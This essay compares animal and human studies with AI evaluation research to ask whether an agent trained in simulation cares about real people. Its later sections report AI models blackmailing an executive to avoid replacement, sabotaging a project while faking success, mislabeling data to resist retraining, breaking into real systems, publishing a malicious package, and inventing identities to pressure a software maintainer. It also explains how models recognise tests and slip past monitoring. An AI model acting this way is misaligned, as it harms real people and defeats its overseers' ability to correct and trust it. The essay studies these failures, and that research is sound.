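The psychologist Justin Wood has raised chicks with only simulated objects, which would be unethical to do with children. In *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations at the onset of visual object experience* (2013), he hatched chicks in darkness and moved them to chambers in which two of the walls were display screens. The chambers contained no objects except those shown on the screens, and even the food was loose grain, which has no fixed shape.

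Newly hatched chicks *imprint*, which means they become attached to a conspicuous moving thing they see early in life and try to stay near it. On a farm this is usually their mother, but in Wood's chambers it was a virtual object that turned back and forth through a limited range of angles. After a week, he showed the chicks that object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, and measured which they stayed close to.

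The chicks mostly stayed with the object they had grown up with, even when it appeared from angles they had never seen. Wood made this difficult by showing the unfamiliar object from the old angle, so that its image could be closer to what the chicks were used to. Their attachment therefore followed something more like the object's three-dimensional shape than a stored picture, although they had only ever seen it on a flat screen.

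A later experiment tested whether the chicks' attachment depended on separate features or on how those features were combined. In *Newly Hatched Chickens Solve the Visual Binding Problem* (2014), Wood raised chicks with an object that had a different coloured shape on each face, such as a purple circle and a yellow triangle. The chicks could tell it from an object with a purple triangle and a yellow circle. Both objects have the same colours and shapes, so an attachment to purple or to circles would not have been enough.

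How much the chicks could generalise depended on small details of their upbringing. Wood and Samantha Wood reported in 2016 that chicks raised with a slowly rotating object recognised it from new angles and at new speeds, while chicks raised with the same object rotating faster did not. It would have been hard to guess from looking at the object that its speed determined how widely the chick's attachment would apply. The designers of the village might similarly determine how widely the agent applies its concept of a person through some choice they never thought about, such as how quickly the villagers turn their heads.

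These chicks' visual experience is closer to the village agent's than any of the children's is, because the chicks have seen only a rendered world. But all three studies also ran their tests on screens. The results show that an attachment formed in a simulation can survive large changes in appearance within it, but leave open whether a chick would follow a solid object of the same shape.

This would be fairly simple to test. An experimenter could switch off the screens and place a solid copy of the familiar object at one end of the chamber and an unfamiliar solid object at the other. If the chick went to the copy, it would have recognised the object. To measure how much the chick values the copy relative to the image, the experimenter could switch one screen back on and have the chick choose between them.

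Even if a chick left the screen for the solid copy, that wouldn't fully answer the question about the village. Chicks on a farm attach to their own mother, not to hens in general, so an imprinted chick might take the copy to be the individual it already knew. The agent has to extend its care to people it has never met. Imprinting also requires no concept of a mother. It begins with a crude rule, like the inborn detectors in Cannell's proxy matching, and works because the first large moving thing a chick sees is nearly always a hen. Wood's chicks followed the same rule and became attached to a shape on a wall.

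### Adults who know that the harm isn't real

Studies of how adults treat virtual or imaginary victims can show how much a person's care depends on believing that the victim is real, but not whether a concept formed in a simulation applies to anyone outside it. This is because adults, unlike the village agent, learned about people from real people.

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006), Mel Slater and colleagues adapted Milgram's 1960s experiment to use a virtual victim. Milgram had told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers didn't know that. Slater's 34 volunteers knew that their victim was a computer-generated woman. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her as she became distressed, protested and demanded to stop.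 The other 11 communicated with her only by text.

The volunteers who could see and hear her tended to respond as if the situation were real, even though they believed nobody was there. This showed in the feelings they reported, their behavior and bodily signs of stress such as heart rate. It fits Byrnes's explanation of why a cartoon lamp can be touching.

Of the 23, 17 still gave all 20 shocks, three gave 19, and the others stopped after 18, 16 and 9. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much weight participants gave to the simulated person. Someone who cared a great deal about real people could have finished the session with a clear conscience, because the shocks hurt no one. The study also had no comparison group who gave shocks to a real person.

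*Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication of the Milgram obedience study* (2018), a follow-up, found a subtler sign of concern. Mar Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues put 40 volunteers through a similar session and listened to how they read out the possible answers. The volunteers tended to stress the correct word, as if to help the virtual learner avoid the next shock, and they did this more than a control group that read the same words outside the simulation. So they helped her when it was easy and within the rules, but they kept pressing the button.

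The worry about the village agent is that it might believe the town is simulated. Slater's result suggests that this belief need not stop it from reacting to an injured man, if its reactions are as automatic as ours. But the agent might react without protecting him, since people who are visibly upset can go on giving shocks. The volunteers who only had text also reacted much less, so an agent like this might respond to a man who screamed and do little for one who sent it a message.

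The volunteers had spent decades with real people whose cries meant real pain, and the virtual woman set off responses they had learned from those people. The agent has no such experience. Their care had to extend from real people to an artificial one, while the agent's has to extend from artificial beings to real ones. A resemblance strong enough for the first may not be strong enough for the second. No one has yet run even the simplest test of this, which would be to show a solid object to a chick that has seen only virtual ones.

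### What people say they would do

Designers who can't observe an agent in the town could describe an accident there and ask the agent what it would do. Research on how people answer such questions is discouraging. *What we say and what we do* (2012), by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, compared real and imagined decisions. Volunteers could keep money by letting another person receive painful electric shocks, or give it up to spare that person. Some volunteers made the choice for real and watched the results on video, while others only imagined it.

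Most people who imagined the choice said they would not hurt somebody for money, but nearly everyone who faced it did so at least some of the time. In a second experiment, the team added more and more detail to the imagined version, including about the money, and people's answers moved closer to what others had done.

In the bare imagined version, the money was imaginary too, so people gave up nothing by being kind. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of how much they cared about the victims, and don't show that people care more about imaginary victims than about real ones. The improvement with added detail suggests that a designer who asks the agent about an accident should say exactly what it would lose by helping. The designer should still treat its answer with some caution.

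The "real" condition was partly staged. The volunteers believed they were watching live shocks, but the researchers had recorded the videos in advance. The groups therefore differed in what they believed and what they stood to gain, not in whether their decisions hurt anyone. An agent on its first morning in the town can likewise act only on what it believes about the man in front of it.

The comparison doesn't fit the agent's years in the village. FeldmanHall's volunteers knew when they were imagining, whereas the agent didn't think of the baker as hypothetical. It also gave up real advantages to protect her, such as time and the quickest route for its cart. In this it behaved more like the volunteers who actually faced the choice, except that the baker was simulated.

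### Learning that one's life was a simulation

The designers also need to know how the agent will respond if it discovers that the villagers were software. Felipe De Brigard asked students a similar question in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). He was responding to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had asked whether we would plug into a machine that gave us any experiences we liked. Most people say no, and philosophers often take this as evidence that we value contact with reality and not just pleasant experiences.

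De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that such a machine had produced their whole life so far, and that they could stay connected or return to their real life. When their real life was as a prisoner in a maximum-security prison, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. They split roughly evenly when he told them only that their real life was very different from the one they knew, and also when their real self was a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

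The students would have left even for the prison if they had valued reality above everything else, and many more of them would have left for Monaco if they had cared only about how life felt. De Brigard suggests that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real. If so, Nozick's question partly measured the same preference, because plugging in also means giving up one's present life.

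Suppose the village agent had a similar preference. When it found the server, it might keep caring about the villagers exactly as before and ask to return to them. That would benefit the baker but not the man on the pavement, and it might even harm him if the agent came to see its work in the town as an interruption.

The survey is weak evidence about this. It asked about a whole life, so a student could have chosen to stay because she loved her family, feared the unknown or disliked Monaco. It also recorded what people said about an imagined choice, and FeldmanHall's volunteers show how unreliable that can be. Finally, the students were only pretending that their lives had been simulated. Anyone who chose to return could picture the real world as full of people like her friends, because she had learned from those friends what people are. The agent doesn't start with that reassurance, and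 its designers want to find out whether it sees the townspeople as the same kind of beings it knew in the simulation.

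## Experiments that vary whether a language model takes a scenario as real

De Brigard's students only imagined that their lives had been staged, but language models often do act in staged settings and sometimes realize it. Developers test them in invented companies with invented colleagues, and can compare how a model treats those colleagues when the setting seems real to the model and when it seems fake.

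Unlike the village agent, a language model learned about people from human writing, so its word "person" may already refer to real ones. It learned to take actions later, mostly in practice environments that developers built, so it resembles the agent that already spoke English when it arrived in the village. Its concept of a person very probably applies to the man on the pavement. Experiments on it can therefore show whether an agent with that concept treats people differently when it thinks they aren't real, but not whether a concept learned from villagers would apply to him.

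### An office with one way out

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an AI that handles email for a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that Kyle, an executive, is about to replace it with another AI and is having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid replacement. For example, colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and nobody could reach the rest of the board in time.

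Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs. The figure rose to 96% when the model also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

They then added a notice to the blackmail scenario telling the model that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should work out which before doing anything else. In 500 runs, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the scenario was real in 107, wrote that it was an evaluation in 324, and gave no verdict in 69. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs it called real and in 6.5% of those it called an evaluation.

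If the model's good conduct had depended on believing that Kyle was real, the difference should have gone the other way. But the researchers didn't randomly assign which runs took the scenario as real. Every run began from the same text, and what the model happened to write determined which group the run fell into.

Leaning towards blackmail could therefore have made the model more likely to describe the danger as real, much as people talk themselves into facts that suit a decision. Among runs with a verdict, the model called the scenario real in 74% of the about 80 that ended in blackmail, but in only 14% of the 351 that didn't. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions, so a model that writes "this is real" may not be treating the scenario as real.

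The researchers chose which runs would include the notice, so this comparison is more revealing. The model blackmailed Kyle in at least 86% of runs without the notice. When the notice was included, the rate was at most 30%, even if every run without a verdict is counted as blackmail. But the notice both raised the possibility of a test and told the model to stop and think, and either could have lowered the rate.

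### A test removes the motive as well as the victim

If the office is staged, neither Kyle nor the replacement that blackmail would prevent is real. A model that doubts the scenario therefore has less reason either to spare Kyle or to threaten him.

Suppose a model thinks the scenario is real with probability *p*. It puts a value *b* on avoiding replacement and a weight *h* on the harm to Kyle, and it expects a cost *c* if it misbehaves in a test. Then blackmail is worth

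*p* × (*b* − *h*) − (1 − *p*) × *c*

With *b* = 3, *h* = 2 and *c* = 1, blackmail is worth 0.8 when the model is 90% sure that the scenario is real, and −0.6 when it is 20% sure. This model would behave as Claude Opus 4 did even though it cares about Kyle, because it cares more about not being replaced. If *h* were 4, it would never choose blackmail, even if it were certain that the scenario was real.

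Language models may not weigh costs and benefits like this. But the example shows that giving too little weight to the victim could explain the blackmail results. To test whether a model's concern depends on the victim being real, researchers would have to vary whether the model thinks the victim is real while keeping its motive the same.

### Other attempts to vary the belief

A stronger method is to edit what the model has written about being tested. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research did this in 2025 with models that write out their reasoning before they act. They counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from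 the reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks.

This matters because the same researchers had trained two models to avoid covert actions, and the measured rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that some of this improvement may reflect models getting better at recognising tests.

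A model can misbehave even when it suspects that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models in charge of a fictional research project that some of the models objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs, for instance by replacing a file so that the experiment appeared to succeed but changed nothing. It did so in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected a test, and in four of the eight in which it didn't. The sample is too small to show whether sabotage was more or less likely when the model voiced suspicion.

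### How well models recognise tests

All of these comparisons rely on what models write, and a model can distinguish a test from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared the internal activity of six models on real users' messages and on questions from standard tests. A simple classifier using only this activity could partly separate the two in every model. Given one of each, it would rank the test question as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the models almost never mentioned a test in their answers, and the internal signal hardly correlated with what they wrote.

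The signal was already present in one family of models before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a model may learn what tests look like by reading about them. But the signal may not reflect any idea of being tested. Many test questions look nothing like ordinary conversation, so a classifier that picks out school mathematics problems would do fairly well without detecting such an idea.

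*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) looked for the same signal in 35 models. Its best classifier scored 86% on the same kind of measure. The signal was usually clearest just before the middle of the network, but changing the models' behaviour took a strong intervention at several layers. A model can therefore contain the information that it is in a test without making much use of it.

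More capable models seem to recognise tests more often. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI cites Needham and colleagues, among others, for the observation that models become more aware of their own situation as they become more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the test conversations, far more than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic declined to publish full results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on an expanded set of blackmail and similar scenarios. Anthropic explained, in a passage Willison quotes, that the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests and probably did so silently in other runs.

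The problem persists in 2026. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 5 describes internal activity that appears to largely distinguish tests from real use, and its *Claude Fable 5* describes awareness of testing that models don't always voice. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, by an outside critic, argues that Anthropic's published assessments underestimate this awareness.

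### Weakening the internal signs of a test

Researchers can avoid relying on what a model says by changing the internal activity that accompanies the idea of a test. This resembles the experiment in which researchers made a maze-solving network go to a place with no cheese, but the idea of a test is much harder to locate inside a network than the idea of cheese.

Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had taken deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 test runs of scenarios involving blackmail and similar misconduct. But Anthropic also said, as quoted by Futurism's *Out of Alignment*, that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test, so some of its good conduct might depend on that recognition.

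Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers identified patterns of internal activity related to tests, fiction and suspicious content, and weakened them one at a time. They then gave the model 100 scenarios in which it could benefit from misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. With no pattern weakened, the model mentioned a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none. Weakening any of the patterns made it mention tests less, and weakening some of them also led to misconduct, in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios.

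Disturbing a network at random might also make it behave badly, so the researchers tried weakening ten unrelated patterns by a similar amount. The model never misbehaved, and although it still mentioned tests less than usual, the drop was smaller.

The effect varied widely between sets of scenarios. Misconduct rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Even in the worst condition on the original 100 scenarios, the model did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of them without interference. So the model's idea that it is being tested can explain only part of the improvement.

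Most of these scenarios involve files and records, with nobody in obvious pain. In one exception, from a separate set of longer simulations, the model ran mining equipment and discovered that toxic waste was reaching three villages downstream. Normally it recognised the scene as a test and refused to take part "even in a simulation". When the researchers weakened a pattern they had labelled "fake or suspicious content", the model kept production going. A clinic reported 47 people with acute poisoning, and the model described the health effects as a manageable trade-off.

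Two transcripts prove little by themselves because a model's answers vary from run to run. But across 50 longer simulations, weakening this pattern increased several kinds of misconduct, as did weakening a pattern that distinguished fictional scenarios from real ones. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or the direction of the scenario, and didn't start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

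Anthropic has since repeated the method, with similar results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that the intervention modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception or self-preservation. Writing about Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

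These interventions come closer to a randomised comparison than sorting runs by what the model wrote, because the researchers decide when to weaken a pattern. But the researchers can't be sure what else they have changed. Anthropic says that the patterns might combine the idea of a test with something about ethics, though it considers this unlikely, and that the intervention may have impaired the model's reasoning in some cases. In one such case, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without intervention.

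### Models that behave worse in tests

OpenAI found a difference in the opposite direction, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen studied whether six models respected warnings they came across during a task, comparing a staged test with roughly similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

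Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. What they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they suspected one. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed instead that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, which would make ignoring the warning the right response, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

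This comparison also has a selection problem, because a run that took the warning seriously from the start was probably more likely to guess that the test was about warnings. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company's experiments also suggest that a model's idea of what is being tested helps explain the gap. It adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing them.

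### Three explanations

A model might care only about real people. It would then not count harm in a staged office as harm, just as a novelist can kill off a character without being a murderer. This would be a good value for the town, but a staged test would make the model look worse than it is. A model with this value should behave better when it takes the people in a scenario as real.

OpenAI's comparison fits this prediction, although warnings in programming tasks usually protect files rather than people. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 results don't fit it. Weakening the pattern for fiction should have made the people in the scenarios seem more real, so a model that cared only about real people should have become more careful. The blackmail results also conflict with the prediction, unless the model cared about Kyle but less than it cared about avoiding replacement.

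Alternatively, models might behave well mainly when they think somebody is testing them. This fits the interventions on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the edited reasoning in the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Behaving this way need not involve a plan to deceive. Anthropic points out that noticing a test could remind a model of its ethical principles, as passing a police car reminds drivers of the speed limit. But the explanation doesn't account for the financial scenarios, where misconduct stayed at zero, or for models that respected warnings more in real use.

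If this were true of the village agent, the danger of mistaken context would be reversed. The agent might help the injured man because it thought the town was another test, and stop helping people once it was convinced the town was real.

The remaining possibility is that a model plays whatever part the scene seems to call for. A story with a secret affair, a deadline and no other way out seems to call for blackmail, and a scene that looks like an ethics test calls for a speech about ethics. Anthropic acknowledges a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail because the story supplied it. Role-playing would explain why weakening the idea of a test mostly made Claude Sonnet 4.5 go along with scenarios, and why OpenAI's models did worse when they misjudged what the test was for. This explanation fits more of the results than either of the other two, but partly because almost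 any behaviour suits some part.

An experiment by Lynch and colleagues suggests that models aren't only playing parts. They asked models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction for ethical reasons. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure was 3.3%. The researchers assigned the prompts and kept the transcripts the same, so the stated consequence caused the difference. The model behaved as if it cared what would happen outside the conversation. It could still have been playing the part of an AI with principles, and some models wrote in their reasoning that the setup was an attempt to manipulate them.

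Some of the results also have a more innocent possible explanation. Anthropic suggests that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how Claude Opus 4.6 recognises attempts at misuse. A strange request deserves suspicion whether it comes from a researcher or a criminal. Weakening that suspicion would then make the model easier to fool, which is a different fault from caring less about people. Mowshowitz says this shouldn't be hard to test.

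### An experiment that would separate them

Existing experiments usually change several beliefs at once. A model that decides it is in a test tends to conclude both that the people are invented and that somebody is judging it. A better experiment would vary these two beliefs separately, for example in these four settings:

| | The model believes it is being assessed | The model believes nobody is assessing it |
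|---|---|---|
| It believes the people are real | A live helpdesk during an announced audit | The same helpdesk on an ordinary day |
| It believes the people are simulated | A helpdesk with invented customers | Background characters in a game that nobody is watching |

The researchers would randomly assign runs to the settings. In each setting, the model could finish its task faster by hurting someone, with the same benefit each time. If it cares only about real people, its conduct should depend on whether the people seem real. If it behaves well only under assessment, its conduct should depend on whether it seems to be under assessment. To check whether it is playing a part, the researchers could present the same facts once as a thriller and once as a dull list of tickets. A large difference in its conduct between the two versions would suggest that it is.

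The result could still be hard to interpret if the model has learned to act the same way whether or not it thinks a scenario is real. Anthropic's published principles for Claude include "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A model that followed them would treat the audited and unaudited helpdesks alike, and might spare the game characters as well, out of caution. That would be good for safety but would be little evidence of whether the model valued the characters. The researchers could find out by having it choose between preventing harm to a character and preventing a smaller harm to a real customer.

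Researchers can avoid harming real customers by intercepting the model's actions before they take effect, but it is harder to make the model believe that the customers are real. OpenAI has come closest in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which researchers replay real conversations with identifying details removed. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use. When the model has to use software tools, however, another model has to invent the tools' replies, and OpenAI says that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the setting is artificial. In 2026, agents also mistook real systems for part of an exercise.

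## Incidents in which AI agents took real systems for simulated ones

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems, and that the six runs affected three organisations.

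All six were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking ability in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that had built the exercises. They also set no limits on where the model could look. The models were in roughly the position the village agent would be in on its first morning in the town if its designers had told it that it was still in the village.

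### How the models read the signs

Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs. The exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real one, and when the model couldn't get into its simulated target, it found the real company's systems instead. In all four runs it eventually wrote that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

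Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package in a public software library, expecting a fictional company to install it. Early in the run it considered that the library might be real. It wrote that publishing there would then be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the sites' security certificates, which were genuine, and it took the year on the computers' clocks, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the scene. It published the package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. When automated security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in a simulation.

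For most of its run, the third model, an unreleased research model, treated the machines it reached as part of the exercise. Late in the run, it noticed that a machine it had broken into had no connection with the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic observed in July that the newest of the three models had behaved best, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. Its longer assessment, published in September, supported that caution. Researchers replayed the research model's run from the moment the model recognised the real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, and in none when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. Evidence of a real victim did influence the model, but the good outcome of the original run may have been largely luck.

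The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and meanwhile broke into a third party's machine, which it assumed was part of the exercise. A working command might have prevented this. When researchers gave the research model permission to stop without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

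### Honest error or convenient error

Anthropic initially judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had mistaken real systems for simulations, arguably with good reason, since designers of such exercises often include realistic details.

A sign that a system is real should move a model less if a good simulation would often show the same sign. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees ten independent signs that it is on the real internet. If each sign is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, and the model should be about 91% sure that it is real. If each sign is only 1.1 times as likely, the model should still be about 97% sure that it is in a simulation, so an honest model could see a lot of realistic detail and still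 be wrong.

By September Anthropic had changed its view. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. It now blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

In the assessment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each of its actions separately, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly judged only 1% of them that way. This gap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because even an unbiased model would have shown some of it. The fresh copies didn't have the instruction that ruled out internet access, and the researchers asked them directly whether each output looked real.

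The model's answers are harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers stopped at many points in the record of the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published, it almost never did, although it had dealt with real websites in between. It also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27% of answers, against 13%).

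In another test, the researchers changed the evidence just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it took steps towards the attack in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. If the model was willing to attack because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

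When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, the model never pursued its original route to publication, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. One would expect this from a model that gave real victims some weight, but too little.

Suppose finishing the exercise earns a model 1 point and attacking a real system loses it *h* points. If the model thinks there is a 5% chance that the target is real, it should go ahead only if *h* is less than 20. At 1%, it should go ahead if *h* is less than 100. A model can therefore keep both a fairly strong aversion to harming people and a plan that conflicts with it by lowering its estimate of the chance that the target is real. Mythos 5 did something like this in one exchange, where it put the chance at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called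 that figure "a lazy hedge" and reduced it to 1 or 2%. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some risk, it then expressed complete certainty that the target was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

This needn't mean that the model was lying, or even that it wanted a particular conclusion. Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints of unspoken doubt. Part of the explanation may be that the model kept doing what it was already doing. A reminder to leave alone any system not named in the task stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, seemingly because the model's own recent activity weakened the reminder's effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four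 models* describes the behaviour as following instructions "on a false premise it defended against contrary evidence", which fits whether the model wanted a particular conclusion or was just continuing what it had started.

All of this evidence comes from the company that built the models. The company relied heavily on AI graders to classify the models' answers, and a replay starts from a record that already contains questionable actions, which may encourage the model to take more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to the records.

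### Which kind of failure these were

The agent that steps over an injured man may have a concept that doesn't cover him, fail to recognise him, give him too little weight or be mistaken about its context. The first explanation is unlikely for Mythos 5. Before launching the attack, it wrote that the attack would be wrong on the real internet, so its idea of wrongdoing did extend to real victims.

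| Model | Did it think its target was real? | What it told itself | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | The company is part of the exercise | Mistaken context, but about permission |
| Mythos 5 | Briefly | This is a simulated internet | Mistaken context, probably with too little weight |
| Research model | Not until near the end | This is a sealed copy of the internet | Mistaken context |
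| Early Opus 4.6 | It mostly didn't ask | These machines belong to the exercise | Mistaken context, but about permission |

Opus 4.7 knew that it was dealing with a real company and real users, so it doesn't fit the original description of mistaken context, which was a belief that the real town is another simulation. Its mistake was about whether it was authorised to carry out the attack. When researchers questioned it at different points in the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation.

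The replays support this reading. With the record unchanged, Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real site in about 69% of them. Adding a registration record for an established business made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the site denying permission reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked who exactly had granted permission, the model conceded every time that it had none, though it had rarely raised the question itself.

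The village agent could make the same mistake. It might know that the man on the pavement is real but take him for a stuntman who had agreed to fall. Teaching it only to tell real places from simulated ones would not have prevented this.

An agent may also recognize that the computer systems are real but mistake the people for simulated ones. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents, in which models could deceive people as well as attack computers. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In about three quarters of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers and networks were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm after writing that both the systems and the people were real.

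This suggests that an agent could accept the town as a real place and still take the townspeople for machines. But the models in this test were right that no humans were there. Some may have noticed that the supposedly human messages read as if a language model had written them. The result is therefore better evidence of how models excuse their actions than of how they would treat a real person.

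### Agents that deceived a real person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 attempts by seven models at hacking exercises. In ten attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

The worst case also involved Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

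Deceiving someone requires some understanding of what that person will believe. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical paper that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. According to the summary, the agent timed a comment from one false identity so that it would look independent of another. The agent was modelling readers who notice coincidences and trust second opinions. So it could apply a concept of people to the maintainer well enough to predict him, though this doesn't show that it cared about him.

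These agents may not have known that the people they deceived were real. AISI says that its evidence on this is mixed, and that it can't yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The agent also seems to have chosen the project because it wrongly thought the project was connected to the exercise. If so, it may have regarded the maintainer as another character in the exercise, whom it was free to bluff.

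The exercise may also have encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI says this can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The agents also hadn't been told not to manipulate people. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that Anthropic similarly stressed in its reply the lack of specific restrictions on how the agents should use the internet.

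Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, in 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The problem isn't confined to one developer, but these numbers aren't enough to establish how common it is. AISI had no matching set of runs in which the agents knew for certain that the maintainer was real.

### What practice in simulations may have taught the models

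Anthropic also looked for a cause in how it trains its models. Many of the training environments are simulated, so the models may have learned to assume that they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This is a reasonable guess in a new setting. But in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour because the website or application was fake. In one example, it had no payment card, so it paid for a ticket with a colleague's, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

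The model was right about the sandbox, but it caused harm later when it made the same excuse on the real internet. Such excuses became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doesn't claim that training caused the incident in this way. It found no single root cause, but it did find a partial remedy in impossible exercises that reward the model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more exercises designed to teach appropriate boundaries averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the released model's training, and now calls that a mistake.

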